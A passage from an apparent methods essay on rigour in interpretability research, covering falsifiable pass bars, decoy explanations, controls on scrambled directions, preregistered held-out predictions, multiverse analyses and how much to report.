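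But a bar is useful only if the explanation could fail it. McCann acknowledges that the other three bars were trivial for the original network. The explanation was a labelled copy of the network's weights, so the weights were bound to match, and the method for predicting the interventions' effects was mathematically almost the same as measuring them. The bars became real tests when McCann applied the explanation to four other training runs, where the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69, far below the required 0.99. McCann also built a decoy by damaging the network's output for bracket depth, which increased the divergence nearly 1,000-fold. A decoy is an easy way to check that a bar separates good explanations from bad ones.

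**Controls specific to the variable.** In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the hidden states that encodes which option the expert had chosen, removed it, and measured the effect on the start of the explanation.

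In Llama-3.2-3B, removing this direction had more effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry, in all three repetitions. Many papers would have run only this control. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which can't encode the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the standard fixed in advance, which required this share to be reliably below 50%. A multiverse analysis over layers, prompts and metrics might have shown a positive effect in every specification, since they could all share the same artefact. The effect was also only about 0.3% as large as that of changing which option the expert named.

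Passing such a test isn't conclusive either. Llama-3.2-1B passed for one type of intervention, but the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit in the geometric control. This difference in size could explain the larger effect. For the sink example, a comparable control would block the same amount of attention to tokens that aren't sinks.

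**Predictions on held-out cases.** Patil and colleagues first studied what their networks represent while solving one set of equations. Before training networks on three new equations, they stored a time-stamped record of five predictions and a digital fingerprint of the analysis code. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 items passing. For instance, a simple linear model could recover the diffusion term of one equation almost perfectly from the hidden states ($R^2 = 0.99$). In 95% of control networks, which were untrained or trained on other equations, $R^2$ was at most 0.15.

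A multiverse analysis reuses cases the researcher already has, so it can't replace a test on new ones. For example, Yang and Song's early signal of a coming sink survived several changes of definition, but on 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the gain from the signal exactly two layers ahead was no longer clearly above zero.

Successful predictions can still be interpreted in different ways. Patil and colleagues found that a simple formula based on the network's output could recover much of the equations' advection terms, so finding those terms in the hidden states is weaker evidence than it seems. The diffusion terms are better evidence, because the same formula recovered them much less well. Fixing the analysis in advance also protects results that the researchers didn't want. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features in Gemma, reported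 the reverse of what was predicted. Readers can be fairly sure that nobody steered the analysis towards that result, but another reasonable analysis might still give a different one, and only a multiverse analysis would show that.

### Too many results to read

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm readers and hide real effects. This is a good reason to leave out options that nobody would defend as a paper's only analysis, and to include only one of any group that is nearly identical. It is a weaker reason to omit the other results, since most of them can go in an appendix. In the sink example, the choice of score, query range or summary over layers never changes which model comes out higher, so the main text needs only the narrower claim and the four-row table that compares thresholds with and without a start token.

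Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and a standard template could do the same. They recommend minimal guidelines that experts can revise. An exploratory study that only suggests heads to investigate doesn't need the full template and can just publish every head's score. The full report is worth the effort when others will act on the claim, for example by removing the heads it names or citing it as evidence that a deployed system is safe.
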